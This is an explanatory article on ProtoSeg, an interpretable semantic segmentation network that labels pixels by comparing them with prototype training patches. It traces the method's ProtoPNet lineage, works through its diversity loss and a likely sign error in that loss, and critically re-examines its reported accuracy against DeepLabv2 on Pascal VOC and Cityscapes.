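# Bartosz Zieliński and ProtoSeg: prototypical parts for interpretable semantic segmentation

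## Before ProtoSeg: explaining image labels with example patches, 2019–2022

ProtoSeg is a neural network for semantic segmentation, the task of giving every pixel of an image a class label such as road, car or person. It explains each label by pointing to similar patches from its training images. Mikołaj Sacha, Dawid Rymarczyk, Łukasz Struski, Jacek Tabor and Bartosz Zieliński, all at the Jagiellonian University in Kraków, presented it in *ProtoSeg* (2023) at WACV, a computer vision conference. Four of them had already built two image classifiers on the same idea. Two other methods are also called ProtoSeg. One, from Zhou, Wang and colleagues in *Rethinking Semantic Segmentation* (2022), is a segmenter whose prototypes are averages of pixel vectors. The other, from Qin, Han and colleagues in *Unified 3D Segmenter As Prototypical Classifiers* (2023), is for 3D point clouds.

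A segmentation network first uses a backbone to turn the image into a feature map, a coarse grid of vectors that each describe one region. A 224 × 224 image might become a 7 × 7 grid, with each vector corresponding to a region about 32 pixels wide. An image classifier combines the whole grid into one prediction, while a segmentation network makes a prediction at every position and then enlarges the grid of predictions to the size of the original image.

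The usual score is mean intersection over union, or mIoU. The score for one class is the number of pixels that both the model and the human annotators gave that class, divided by the number that either gave it. If an image has 20 pixels of car and 80 of road, and a model labels 20 pixels as car but gets only 15 of those right, the overlap for car is 15 pixels and the union is 20 + 20 − 15 = 25, which makes 60%. For road, the overlap is 75 and the union is 85, which makes about 88%. The mIoU is the average of the two, 74%. This is lower than the 90% of pixels the model labelled correctly because the small car class counts as much as the large road class.

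### Explanations added afterwards, and explanations built in

A high mIoU doesn't explain why a model assigned a particular label. Post hoc explanation applies a separate method to a model after it has been trained. In computer vision, this method often produces a saliency map, a heatmap of the pixels that mattered most to the output. In a self-explainable model, the explanation is instead part of how the model computes its answer.

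Post-hoc methods are convenient because they leave the model unchanged, but Zieliński and his co-authors think this convenience comes with less reliable explanations. Rymarczyk, Struski and colleagues (2020), in *ProtoPShare*, warned of "unfaithful and fragile" explanations, and Sacha and colleagues of "biased and fragile" ones. Both papers support this criticism by citing *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* by Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018).

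That source supports a narrower claim. Adebayo and colleagues replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, layer by layer, and checked whether the saliency maps changed. They also trained networks on shuffled labels and compared the maps with those from properly trained networks. A map that stays the same in either test cannot be explaining what the network learned. Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM failed. Plain gradients passed, as did Grad-CAM, which others later adapted to segmentation. Yona and Greenfeld (2021) argued in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* that some of these failures may be artifacts of the chosen tasks. The tests therefore give good reason to distrust particular saliency methods, but not to reject post-hoc explanation altogether.

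A better argument for self-explainable models doesn't require such an experiment. A post-hoc method has to reconstruct the reasons for a decision and can get them wrong. This particular error can't occur if a model computes its answer from the explanation.

### ProtoPNet

Zieliński's group started from ProtoPNet, the prototypical part network. Chen, Li and colleagues (2018), in *This Looks Like That*, designed it to imitate how an ornithologist justifies an identification, by noting that this bird's head looks like the head of a known species. They tested it mainly on CUB-200-2011, a set of photographs of 200 bird species. The paper appeared at the NeurIPS conference in 2019.

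The backbone turns a photograph into a 7 × 7 feature map. ProtoPNet also stores ten prototypes per species, 2,000 in all, each a learned vector of the same length as the vectors in the map. For every prototype $p$ and every patch vector $z$ it computes a similarity score from the distance between them:

$$g(z,p)=\log\frac{\lVert z-p\rVert^2+1}{\lVert z-p\rVert^2+\epsilon}$$

The small constant $\epsilon$ keeps the score finite. The score reaches its maximum, $\log(1/\epsilon)$, when the two vectors are identical, and falls towards zero as they move apart. The 49 scores for one prototype form its activation map. ProtoPNet keeps only the highest, so each prototype contributes a single score for the whole image.

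A last layer multiplies these numbers by weights and adds them up for each species, and the species with the highest total is the prediction. In an example from Chen and colleagues, a photograph of a red-bellied woodpecker scores 6.499 against a prototype of that species' head and 4.392 against one of its wing, and both scores count toward the total for red-bellied woodpecker. The explanation shows the same scores used in the prediction, next to the parts of the photograph that matched and the training patches they matched.

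For this to mean anything, the prototypes have to settle on useful parts, and training sees to that in three stages. In the first, the backbone and the prototypes change together while the last layer stays fixed, with a weight of 1 from each prototype to its own class and −0.5 to every other class. The loss is

$$\text{CrsEnt}+\lambda_1\,\text{Clst}+\lambda_2\,\text{Sep}$$

where CrsEnt is cross-entropy, the standard penalty for misclassification, and the two $\lambda$s set the weight of the other terms. The cluster cost, Clst, takes the squared distance between an image's closest patch and the closest prototype of the correct class, averaged over the training images. Lowering it pulls every image towards at least one prototype of its own class. The separation cost, Sep, is the same quantity for prototypes of the wrong classes, with a minus sign in front, so lowering it pushes those prototypes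 away.

The next step, projection, replaces each prototype with the nearest patch vector from the training images of its class. Until then, a prototype is a list of numbers that need not correspond to anything in a photograph, so projection is what allows the user to be shown a real image patch. Chen and colleagues proved that projection does not change a correct and sufficiently confident prediction under certain conditions, mainly that the prototypes move only a little.

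The third stage adjusts only the last layer, with a penalty that drives the −0.5 weights towards zero. Without this penalty, the model could classify an image as species A because it does not look like species B. Pruning can then remove prototypes whose nearest training patches come from a mixture of classes. These prototypes usually show background.

ProtoPNet lost little accuracy by using prototypes. On bird photographs cropped to the bird, it scored at most 3.5 percentage points below the same backbone without prototypes (78.0% against 81.5% for ResNet-152), and with the two VGG backbones it scored slightly higher. Cropping helped, but a street scene can't be cropped to its subject in the same way. On uncropped bird photographs, three single ProtoPNets scored between 72.7% and 75.7%, while ProtoPNets with the same backbones scored 78% to 80% on cropped ones.

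The review *This looks like what?* (2025) lists the usual reasons for calling ProtoPNet inherently interpretable: the last layer is a simple linear model, the decision depends only on the prototypes, and the prototypes reflect meaningful parts of the data. The first two are facts about the architecture, but the third has to be tested, because "looks like" here means a small distance between two vectors, and nothing in the loss ensures that this distance matches human judgments of similarity. Most of the changes Zieliński's group made to ProtoPNet relate to whether the prototypes are meaningful.

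### Zieliński's group and shared prototypes

Zieliński came to the subject from medical imaging. His master's thesis (2007) and doctorate (2012) were about detecting signs of joint disease in hand X-rays. His habilitation (2022), the Polish qualification above the doctorate, was on explainable machine learning with biomedical applications. These details come from the slides of his March 2023 talk, *Interpretable Deep Learning with Prototypical Part*. He was then an associate professor at the Jagiellonian University, led a research team at the institute IDEAS NCBR and worked as a computer vision expert for the company Ardigen.

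The slides argue for interpretable models on the grounds that deep networks are widely used because they perform well, but are black boxes, and "wrong decisions can be costly and dangerous". Jagiellonian University lists Zieliński as the leader, from June 2023, of a grant from NCN, Poland's National Science Centre. NCN's *Interpretable and sustainable artificial intelligence with intuitive explanations* says that the spread of AI brings rising electricity use and a lack of confidence in AI decisions. The funded project studies how to reuse what a model has already learned and how to present its decisions so that users such as physicians trust them. Trust is a slightly awkward goal, since a convincing but wrong explanation would also raise it, but the project also plans to examine how comprehensible or confusing users find the explanations. It also aims to make models perceive similarity more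 as people do, such as by treating two sparrows as more alike than a sparrow and an albatross.

The slides list two limitations of ProtoPNet. Every prototype belongs to one class, so the number of prototypes grows with the number of classes. Similar prototypes from different classes can also lie far apart in the space of vectors. For example, two car models may each have a fender prototype, but ProtoPNet doesn't connect them. The separation cost probably makes this worse, because it pushes patches of one class away from the prototypes of all other classes.

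ProtoPShare, the group's first answer, begins with an ordinary trained ProtoPNet and merges prototypes step by step. Rymarczyk and colleagues did not choose the pairs by distance. They counted two prototypes as similar if they respond alike across the training images:

$$d(p,\tilde p)=\frac{1}{\sum_{x}\big(g(Z_x,p)-g(Z_x,\tilde p)\big)^2}$$

Here $g(Z_x,p)$ is the strongest match of prototype $p$ in image $x$. After each round of merging, the method briefly fine-tunes the last layer. In one case, eighteen prototypes from seventeen bird classes merged into one that shows a belly brighter than the wings. To check the measure, the team showed 57 people two pairs of prototypes at a time, one chosen by the new measure and one by plain distance, and asked which pair was more consistent. Of 285 answers, 195 favoured the new measure and 61 favoured plain distance. This is decent evidence that distance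 between vectors, which ProtoPNet's explanations rely on, is an imperfect guide to what people see as similar. In the same paper, the team also criticised ProtoPNet's pruning because around 30% of the prototypes it removed showed significant parts rather than background.

ProtoPool removes the merging step. In *Interpretable Image Classification with Differentiable Prototypes Assignment*, Rymarczyk, Struski and colleagues (2021) gave the model one pool of 202 prototypes for all 200 bird species, with ten slots per species to be filled from that pool. Each slot starts as a probability distribution over the whole pool. Gumbel-Softmax lets ordinary gradient training sharpen the distribution until a single prototype holds nearly all the probability, and an extra loss term keeps two slots of one species from settling on the same prototype. ProtoPool also changes how a match is scored, using the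 maximum of the activation map minus its average, so a prototype that responds weakly everywhere, as background prototypes tend to, scores low.

The ProtoPool paper compares the models on the bird photographs. With ResNet-34 as the backbone the results were:

| Model | Prototypes | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 1,655 | 79.5 |
| ProtoPShare | 400 | 74.7 |
| ProtoPool | 202 | 80.3 |
| TesNet | 2,000 | 82.7 |

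Merging after training therefore lowered accuracy, while learning the shared pool from the start did not. Rymarczyk and colleagues say that ProtoPool has the highest accuracy on this dataset, ahead of TesNet, another descendant of ProtoPNet. Among single models, this holds only for the version whose ResNet-50 backbone was pretrained on iNaturalist, a large collection of nature photographs. TesNet was ahead with ResNet-34 and ResNet-152, the two backbones on which the paper compares both models. Three ProtoPools combined reached 87.5%, compared with 86.2% for five TesNets. The new matching score made almost no difference to accuracy (85.5% with it, 85.3% without), but it made the highlighted features more salient to people. Forty crowd workers rated their salience on a scale from 1 to 5, and the average was 3.66 with the new score and 2.85 without. The study did not test whether people understood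 the model's decisions better.

### Why segmentation was still a gap

All of this work assigned one label to each image. ProtoPNet keeps only the best match, which works for that task but not for segmentation, because it discards the location of every other match. Sacha and colleagues described interpretable segmentation as an open question with only a few initial works, and singled out two of them.

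In *Towards Emergent Language Symbolic Semantic Segmentation and Model Interpretability*, Santamaria-Pang, Kubricht and colleagues (2020) added two small networks to a U-Net, a segmentation network common in medical imaging, to produce symbolic sentences about its segmentation. A Sender converts the U-Net's output into a string of symbols, a Receiver converts the string back into an image-sized output, and a final layer combines this with the U-Net's own output. On brain scans of 110 patients, the best version, with ten-symbol sentences and a vocabulary of 10,000, reached a Dice score (twice the overlap divided by the summed sizes of the two regions) of 90.0, against 81.4 for an earlier U-Net. Sentences beginning with the symbol 657 tended to correspond to normal tissue, and those beginning with 8584 to tumours.

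Sacha and colleagues are only half right to object that this approach requires a predefined vocabulary. The designers fix the number of symbols in advance, but the symbols acquire their meanings during training. This is arguably the bigger problem, because somebody then has to work out what symbol 657 stands for. Santamaria-Pang and colleagues concede that integer symbols "are not particularly intuitive". The U-Net's output also reaches the final layer directly, so the segmentation can depend on information that never passed through the sentence, a weakness the ProtoSeg paper does not mention.

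The other approach is Seg-Grad-CAM, which Vinogradova, Dibrov and Myers introduced in *Towards Interpretable Semantic Segmentation via Gradient-weighted Class Activation Mapping* (2020). Ordinary Grad-CAM measures how strongly each channel of a feature map affects the score of a class, then adds up the channels, weighted by those strengths, and keeps the positive part as a heatmap. A segmentation network has a class score at every pixel, so Vinogradova and colleagues replaced the single score with the sum of the scores at whichever pixels the user wants explained, whether one pixel, one object or the entire image. When they tried it on Cityscapes, a dataset of street scenes, the heatmap for the sky was strongest on a tree, which they took to be informative about where the sky is.

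The ProtoSeg paper repeats the general charge that such explanations can be unreliable and add bias, this time against Seg-Grad-CAM, and again cites the sanity checks, which Grad-CAM had passed. The charge has better support elsewhere. Vinogradova and colleagues point out that a heatmap for one pixel can extend beyond that pixel's receptive field, the part of the image that can influence its label, and so highlight places that had no effect on the label. *Leveraging CAM Algorithms for Explaining Medical Semantic Segmentation* (2024) later made a related criticism, that Seg-Grad-CAM inherits Grad-CAM's tendency to mark regions that do not contribute to the prediction, and proposed a corrected version.

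Even a faithful heatmap would show only locations. Chen and colleagues had criticized attention maps for classifiers for the same reason, since these maps show which region a network attends to but not which known cases that region resembles. They addressed this by showing the matching training patch, and ProtoSeg does the same for individual positions in the image.

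## How ProtoSeg works

ProtoSeg applies ProtoPNet's prototype comparison at every point of the feature map instead of once for the whole image. The model consists of a backbone, a prototype layer, and a final linear layer that turns similarity scores into class scores.

### From an image to labelled pixels

ProtoSeg first turns an image, such as a street photograph from the 19-class Cityscapes dataset, into a feature map with a vector of 64 numbers at each point. Sacha and colleagues used DeepLab, a standard segmentation network, as the backbone for this step. DeepLab passes the image through ResNet-101, a 101-layer network already trained on a large image collection, and then through a module called atrous spatial pyramid pooling (ASPP). ASPP applies several filters side by side, each sampling the ResNet-101 output at a different spacing, so together they take in both the close and the wider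 surroundings of a point.

The prototype layer holds ten prototypes per class, which makes 190 for Cityscapes and 210 for Pascal VOC, a dataset of photographs with 20 object classes plus a background class. Each prototype is a vector of 64 numbers, and the layer compares it with the vector at every point, using ProtoPNet's similarity score. If the constant $\epsilon$ in that score is 0.0001, a squared distance of 0.1 gives a score of $\log(1.1/0.1001)\approx 2.40$, and a squared distance of 2 gives $\log(3/2.0001)\approx 0.41$. The score drops steeply near the prototype and then flattens, so one close prototype can outweigh several distant ones.

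The last layer adds up the weighted scores for each class, starting from ProtoPNet's weights of 1 for a prototype's own class and −0.5 for every other class. Suppose for simplicity that there are only two classes, car and road, with two prototypes each. A point has squared distances of 0.1 and 2 to the car prototypes, and 2 and 4 to the road prototypes. The similarities are 2.40 and 0.41 for car, and 0.41 and 0.22 for road. The car score is then $2.80-0.5\times 0.63\approx 2.49$ and the road score is $0.63-0.5\times 2.80\approx -0.77$, which a softmax converts into a probability of about 96% for car. (A softmax exponentiates a list of numbers and divides each by the total, so that they sum to 1.)

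The negative weights do less here than they seem to. Write $S_c$ for the summed similarity to the prototypes of class $c$, and $T$ for the summed similarity to all prototypes. With the starting weights, the score of class $c$ is

$$S_c-0.5\,(T-S_c)=1.5\,S_c-0.5\,T$$

At any one point, $T$ is the same for every class, so the predicted class is the one with the largest $S_c$. The −0.5 raises that class's probability but doesn't change which class is predicted.

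ProtoSeg classifies each point from that point's own similarity scores. This is the main change from ProtoPNet, which takes each prototype's maximum similarity over the whole image. In ProtoSeg, a recognisable wheel doesn't help classify the plain car door next to it, except through what the backbone has already mixed into the door's vectors. The prototypes of a class therefore have to cover the whole object, not just its most distinctive parts. On Pascal VOC, background is also a class, with ten prototypes, whereas in ProtoPNet a prototype that shows background is usually a failure.

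The output at this stage is a coarse grid with one score per class at each point. Bilinear interpolation enlarges it to the size of the photograph by giving each pixel a weighted average of the scores at the nearest grid points. Each pixel then takes the class with the highest score. During training, Sacha and colleagues instead shrank the correct labels to the size of the grid, so the model learns from grid points rather than individual pixels.

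For Pascal VOC, following DeepLab, the team fed in each image at three sizes (half, three quarters and full) and took the maximum of the three results at each location. Unlike ProtoPNet's maximum, this one doesn't discard locations. They left this step out for Cityscapes.

### Training in six steps

Training mostly follows ProtoPNet's order, with a warm-up at the start and another round of tuning at the end. These are the steps as Sacha and colleagues describe them:

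| Step | What changes | What stays frozen | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warm-up | ASPP and prototypes | ResNet-101, last layer | 30,000 updates |
| Joint training | ResNet-101, ASPP and prototypes | Last layer | 30,000 updates |
| Projection | Prototypes move to training patches; duplicates go | Backbone, last layer | One pass |
| First tuning | Last layer | Backbone, prototypes | 2,000 updates |
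| Pruning | Prototypes not specific to their class go | Backbone, remaining prototypes | One pass |
| Final tuning | Last layer | Backbone, remaining prototypes | 2,000 updates |

The warm-up exists because ASPP and the prototypes start from random values, and large early corrections to them could damage what ResNet-101 has already learned. Presumably for the same reason, ResNet-101 gets a learning rate ten times lower than the other parts once joint training begins. The team also froze the batch normalization settings, which depend on averages over a batch and would have been noisy with only ten images per batch. The whole procedure took up to 48 hours on one graphics card.

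The length of the warm-up is uncertain. *Multi-Scale Grouped Prototypes for Interpretable Semantic Segmentation* (Porta, Dalsasso and colleagues, 2024) extended ProtoSeg to several image scales and reused most of its settings. Its appendix, *Supplementary* (2025), gives the same 30,000 updates for joint training as ProtoSeg, but only 3,000 for the warm-up. Porta and colleagues may have shortened the warm-up, or one of the two papers may contain a misprint.

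**Projection.** As in ProtoPNet, projection ties each prototype to a real training patch that the model can show to the user. After projection, only the last layer changes, because further training of the ResNet-101 backbone would change the vector that each patch produces, and the displayed patch would no longer match the prototype.

For Pascal VOC, Sacha and colleagues trained on an enlarged set of 10,582 images but projected prototypes only onto the 1,464 images of the original training set, so every patch the Pascal model can show comes from those 1,464. Sometimes two prototypes are projected onto the same patch. Removing duplicates reduced the Pascal model from 210 prototypes to 201 and the Cityscapes model from 190 to 188.

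Projection also has slightly weaker theoretical support in ProtoSeg than in ProtoPNet. The proof by Chen and colleagues requires the prototypes to move only a little, and they relied on the cluster cost to keep the movement small. ProtoSeg has no cluster cost, but its segmentation score did not fall after projection, so the missing guarantee seems not to have mattered on these datasets.

ProtoSeg prunes its prototypes with ProtoPNet's rule, which left 133 for Pascal VOC and 128 for Cityscapes, or between six and seven per class on average. However, when Porta and colleagues trained ProtoSeg, pruning left only one prototype each for rider and aeroplane, which they describe in *Supplementary* as a failure case. ProtoSeg can still label a class that has one prototype, but its explanation can't distinguish between parts of the object.

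**Tuning the last layer.** Both rounds of tuning penalize the size of the weights between prototypes and other classes, with a coefficient of 0.0001. In ProtoPNet this penalty brings these weights from −0.5 to nearly zero, but with ProtoSeg's settings they can barely move. The optimizer, Adam, typically changes a weight by at most about the learning rate per update. At a learning rate of 0.00001, the 2,000 updates in each round can shift a weight by roughly 0.02, or 0.04 over both rounds.

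Measurements in *Supplementary* fit this estimate. In ProtoSeg models that Porta and colleagues trained, the average absolute weight in the last layer was 0.527 on Pascal VOC and 0.523 on Cityscapes, compared with 0.524 and 0.526 for the starting weights. The finished model therefore still works much as it did with its starting weights, and usually picks the class with the largest total similarity. This rule is easy to explain to a user, but the penalty didn't produce the sparse last layer it was meant to.

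### The diversity loss

ProtoSeg omits two terms of ProtoPNet's loss, the cluster cost and the separation cost, because Sacha and colleagues found them redundant. They are probably redundant because segmentation provides far more labels. Each labelled point already trains the model to be close to prototypes of the right class and far from the others, whereas ProtoPNet has only one label per image.

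However, labels at every point do not make the prototypes of one class differ from each other. The class score is a sum, so ten copies of one good car prototype would work about as well as that prototype counted ten times. The segmentation could be accurate while the explanation showed the same thing everywhere. To prevent this, the team used a diversity loss, which penalizes prototypes of one class that respond to the same places. It is the only part of ProtoSeg's training that Zieliński singled out in his 2023 slides.

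To compute it for the car class, take only the points of the feature map whose correct label is car. Leaving out the rest matters, because any two decent car prototypes respond to cars and not to the road, and would look alike if the comparison covered the whole image. For each car prototype $p$, compute the squared distance to each of these points and apply a softmax:

$$v(Z,p)=\operatorname{softmax}\big(\lVert z_{ij}-p\rVert^2 \;\big|\; z_{ij}\in Z,\; Y_{ij}=c\big)$$

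Here $Z$ is the feature map, $Y_{ij}$ is the correct label at position $(i,j)$ and $c$ is the class. If the car covers 300 points, $v$ is a list of 300 positive numbers that sum to 1, so it can be treated as a probability distribution over the car's points.

The next step measures how much the distributions of two prototypes differ. The standard measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, $D_{KL}(U\Vert V)=\sum_i U_i\log(U_i/V_i)$, but it gives different answers depending on which distribution comes first. Jeffrey's divergence averages the two directions:

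$$D_J(U,V)=\tfrac12 D_{KL}(U\Vert V)+\tfrac12 D_{KL}(V\Vert U)$$

It is zero when the distributions are identical and has no upper limit. The loss needs a number that is high when prototypes are alike, so Sacha and colleagues took $\exp(-D_J)$, which is 1 for identical distributions and approaches 0 as they separate. They averaged this over all pairs of the class's $k$ prototypes:

$$\mathcal{L}_J(Z,P_c)=\frac{1}{\binom{k}{2}}\sum_{i<j}\exp\big(-D_J(v(Z,p_i),v(Z,p_j))\big)$$

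Because of the exponential, moving an already well-separated pair further apart barely lowers the loss, so the loss mainly pushes apart pairs that still overlap. The number of pairs grows roughly with the square of the number of prototypes. Ten prototypes per class make 45 pairs, and twenty would make 190. Porta and colleagues note in *Supplementary* that this loss slows ProtoSeg's training considerably when there are many prototypes.

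Finally, the loss averages over the $C$ classes and joins the ordinary cross-entropy loss for classifying the points:

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{CE}+\lambda_J\cdot\frac{1}{C}\sum_{c=1}^{C}\mathcal{L}_J(Z,P_c),\qquad \lambda_J=0.25$$

Since the average lies between 0 and 1, the diversity loss adds at most 0.25 to the total. It affects warm-up and joint training. The formula for the tuning steps also includes it, but it has no effect there because it depends only on the feature map and the prototypes, which are frozen by then.

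### A small example, and a missing minus sign

Suppose a car covers three points. The first prototype has squared distances of (0, 2, 2) to them, so it lies on the first point. The second has squared distances of (2, 2, 0), so it lies on the third. The loss should treat these prototypes as different.

The softmax of (0, 2, 2) is about (0.063, 0.468, 0.468), and the softmax of (2, 2, 0) is about (0.468, 0.468, 0.063). For two softmax distributions, Jeffrey's divergence simplifies to half the sum of the differences in probability times the differences in the inputs:

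$$D_J=\tfrac12\big[(0.063-0.468)(0-2)+0+(0.468-0.063)(2-0)\big]\approx 0.81$$

The similarity is $\exp(-0.81)\approx 0.44$. Two identical prototypes would have a divergence of 0 and a similarity of 1, so moving them apart lowers the loss.

However, the printed formula produces distributions that are backwards. The first prototype sits on the first point, yet that point gets the smallest probability, 0.063. A softmax gives the most weight to the largest inputs, which here are distances, so the points that least resemble the prototype get the most weight. A minus sign in front of the squared distance would reverse this. The first prototype would then have the distribution (0.787, 0.107, 0.107), the divergence would be 1.36 and the similarity would be 0.26.

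Both versions separate the prototypes in this example, and both give a similarity of exactly 1 only when the distances of the two prototypes differ by the same amount at every point. Otherwise, the two versions can give very different similarities. If two prototypes have squared distances of (1, 4, 7) and (1, 7, 4), both are closest to the first point and would highlight the same place, which the loss should prevent. With the minus sign, their similarity is about 0.87, so the loss penalizes them heavily. Without it, the similarity is about 0.07, and the loss treats them as almost perfectly diverse because they are farthest from different points. The printed loss therefore makes the prototypes differ somewhere on the object, but not necessarily where they respond most strongly.

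The missing sign is probably a slip in the paper. Sacha and colleagues write that $v$ "measures the relative activation of the prototype", which is true only with the minus sign, though they also call it a distance vector. They found about half as much overlap between the strongest responses of same-class prototypes when they trained with the loss, so the version they ran worked, whichever it was. Their released code would show which one they used. Later papers repeat the formula as printed. Porta and colleagues do so while describing its aim as keeping prototypes from activating the same region. In *Explainable image segmentation with wavelet-network*, Lieb and Kaszta (2025) replace ProtoSeg's backbone with wavelet transforms and rename $v$ an "activation vector" without adding the sign. The sign is worth checking before reimplementing the loss from these papers.

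### Reading an explanation

ProtoSeg's explanations take two forms. The first is the activation map of a single prototype, enlarged to image size. Sacha and colleagues show these maps for four prototypes of the class cat on three photographs. One prototype responds to the nose, one to the outer rim of the mouth and one mostly to the neck. The fourth responds around the edge of the cat, which the team regards more as low-level information than as a part of the animal.

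The second form combines several prototypes in one picture. The user chooses a class, such as person, and the method colours each pixel of that class according to which of the class's prototypes responds most strongly there. The training images that the prototypes come from appear beside the result, each in a frame of the matching colour. The team's Cityscapes example divides a pedestrian into areas that match prototypes for the legs, the torso and other fragments, including the boundary between the person and the background. To see why the model labelled certain pixels as person, a user can match their colour to a frame and find the training patch that they resembled.

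Chen and colleagues decided how much of the training photograph to show by running it through the finished model, enlarging the prototype's activation map, and drawing the smallest rectangle that contained the pixels in the top 5% of the map. The prototype itself corresponds to one point of the feature map, so the rectangle's size is a display convention.

The coloured picture shows only the strongest prototype at each point, but the label depends on a weighted sum over all the prototypes. Suppose that a point has similarities of 1.0 and 1.0 to two car prototypes, and of 1.5 and 0.1 to two road prototypes. Its strongest match is with road, yet with the starting weights car wins by 1.2 to 0.6. It therefore makes sense to choose the colours only from the prototypes of the predicted class. Even then, the colour doesn't show whether the chosen prototype matched closely or was only the closest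 of several poor matches. The activation maps do show this, so the picture and the maps work best together.

The vectors are also hard to interpret. The prototype layer processes each point separately, but by then the backbone has processed the whole image, and ASPP has deliberately mixed in the wider surroundings. A vector at the centre of a wheel may also carry information about the road beneath it or the car body above. When the model matches that point to a training patch of a wheel, the two vectors are close, and the label depends on this. But the user can't tell from the patch alone whether they are close because both show a wheel or because both lie low on a large object on a street.

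## What the 2023 experiments showed

Sacha and colleagues compared ProtoSeg with DeepLabv2, the version of DeepLab they used as its backbone. ProtoSeg has prototypes where DeepLabv2 has an ordinary classification layer, but the models also differed in other ways, so the difference in mIoU does not isolate the accuracy lost by using prototypes to explain predictions. On Pascal VOC, the other differences account for at least half of the gap.

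### Accuracy on two datasets

Pascal VOC 2012 consists of everyday photographs, with 1,464 images for training, 1,449 for validation and 1,456 for testing. Extra annotations from another group bring the training set to the 10,582 images that ProtoSeg learned from.

Cityscapes is more uniform in subject but more crowded. Cordts, Enzweiler and colleagues filmed streets from a moving car, mostly in Germany, and picked 5,000 frames from 27 cities for detailed labelling (*The Cityscapes Dataset for Semantic Urban Scene Understanding*, 2016). Each frame took more than an hour and a half to label and check. They defined 30 classes but left the rarest out of the benchmark, which has 19. There are 2,975 images for training, 500 for validation and 1,525 for testing. Each city belongs to only one of the three sets, so a model is always scored on streets it did not see in training. The test labels are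 private. When different annotators labelled the same 30 images, they agreed on 96% of the pixels.

These are the mIoU scores:

| Dataset | Image set | ProtoSeg | DeepLabv2 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pascal VOC | Validation | 72.05 | 77.69 | 5.64 |
| Pascal VOC | Test | 72.92 | 79.70 | 6.78 |
| Cityscapes | Validation | 67.23 | 71.40 | 4.17 |
| Cityscapes | Test | 67.04 | 70.40 | 3.36 |

Sacha and colleagues report "no significant decrease" in accuracy, though they also acknowledge a decrease. Gaps of three to seven points make the first description hard to defend. When Porta and colleagues later trained ProtoSeg three times on each dataset, its validation scores varied by only about 0.1 to 0.2 points, so the gaps are not due to chance.

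### Is DeepLabv2 a fair baseline?

The DeepLabv2 scores come from the network's original paper, in which Liang-Chieh Chen, Papandreou and colleagues (2016), in *DeepLab*, added one improvement after another to a plain ResNet-101. On the Pascal validation set they got:

| Version of DeepLabv2 | mIoU |
|---|---|
| ResNet-101 alone | 68.72 |
| + images at three sizes | 71.27 |
| + pretraining on COCO | 73.28 |
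| + random rescaling of training images | 74.87 |
| + ASPP | 76.35 |
| + conditional random field | 77.69 |

ProtoSeg has to match the 77.69 in the last row, and it has no conditional random field (CRF), a clean-up step that runs after the network. A CRF starts from the network's class probabilities at each pixel and adds a penalty whenever two pixels get different labels. The penalty is largest for pixels that are close together and similar in colour. The CRF then searches for the labelling that best balances fitting the probabilities against keeping the penalties low, which tends to move ragged borders onto the visible edges of objects.

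It makes sense to leave the CRF step out of ProtoSeg, because a CRF can change a pixel's label based on the colour of its neighbours, and the prototypes would then no longer explain the label. But the baseline should be scored without a CRF too. Its Pascal score is then 76.35, which reduces the gap from 5.6 points to 4.3.

The other difference is pretraining. The best ProtoSeg started from a ResNet-101 trained to classify ImageNet images, while the DeepLabv2 in the comparison had also trained on COCO, a large collection of photographs with outlined objects. French and colleagues point out in *Semi-supervised semantic segmentation needs strong, varied perturbations* (2019) that COCO's images resemble Pascal's, so training on them is useful preparation for the Pascal test. It raised the DeepLab team's score by 2.01 points. If the gain is about the same with ASPP, DeepLabv2 without COCO or a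 CRF would score around 74.3, 2.3 points above ProtoSeg.

Other groups have trained DeepLabv2 on all the Pascal labels without COCO, and their results support an estimate of this size. French and colleagues got 72.59, and Mittal, Tatarchenko and Brox (2019), in *Semi-Supervised Semantic Segmentation with High- and Low-level Consistency*, got 70.7. ProtoSeg got 72.05 with images at three sizes, which French and colleagues do not describe using. This step gave the DeepLab team 2.55 points, and adding the same gain to the two baselines would put them at roughly 75.1 and 73.3. The prototypes therefore probably lower the Pascal score by one to three points.

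The Cityscapes comparison needs less correction. The CRF added only 0.4 points, so the baseline without it is 71.0 and the gap is 3.8. Sacha and colleagues list this baseline as pretrained on COCO, but the DeepLab team describe no COCO pretraining for Cityscapes. Neither model used several image sizes. French and colleagues got only 67.53 with DeepLabv2, almost the same as ProtoSeg, but they had halved the image resolution. The DeepLab team had found that a smaller network scored 1.9 points higher when trained at full resolution instead of half. ProtoSeg therefore probably falls somewhat further behind DeepLab on Cityscapes than on Pascal.

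The test scores can't be corrected in the same way, because the DeepLab team submitted only the version with the CRF.

Sacha and colleagues also tried ProtoSeg with COCO pretraining, which would have made the Pascal comparison more even, but it scored lower than with ImageNet pretraining. This is odd, since COCO pretraining raised ordinary DeepLabv2's score from 70.7 to 73.6 in experiments by Mittal and colleagues. One possible reason is that COCO pretraining prepares the features for an ordinary classification layer, which separates classes by weighted sums, while ProtoSeg needs patches of the same class to have similar features.

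Sacha and colleagues observe that ProtoSeg captures the overall contours of objects but can be inaccurate in fine details. Most of what it loses on Cityscapes, however, probably comes from choosing the wrong class rather than from coarse borders. Cordts and colleagues shrank the correct Cityscapes labels by a factor of 64, enlarged them again and scored the result as if a model had produced it, and it did about as well as the best models of 2016. DeepLab's grid is only eight times coarser than the image, so a ProtoSeg that chose the right class at every grid point would score far above 67.

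### What the diversity loss changed

To test the diversity loss, Sacha and colleagues trained ProtoSeg with and without it. They measured the percentage overlap between the areas where prototypes of the same class respond most strongly.

| Dataset | Overlap without the loss | Overlap with it | mIoU without the loss | mIoU with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pascal VOC | 48.16 | 26.59 | 69.60 | 72.05 |
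| Cityscapes | 57.99 | 24.09 | 61.60 | 67.23 |

The large fall in overlap is weak evidence that the explanations improved. The overlap score measures almost the same thing that the loss penalizes, so the fall mainly shows that the training worked as intended. A model could also get an overlap of zero by dividing every car into ten arbitrary zones, with one prototype for each, without finding any recognizable parts.

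The activation maps for the class car on Cityscapes are a little more informative. The prototypes are indistinguishable without the loss, but with it they respond to different regions of the car, which Sacha and colleagues take to be semantically different.

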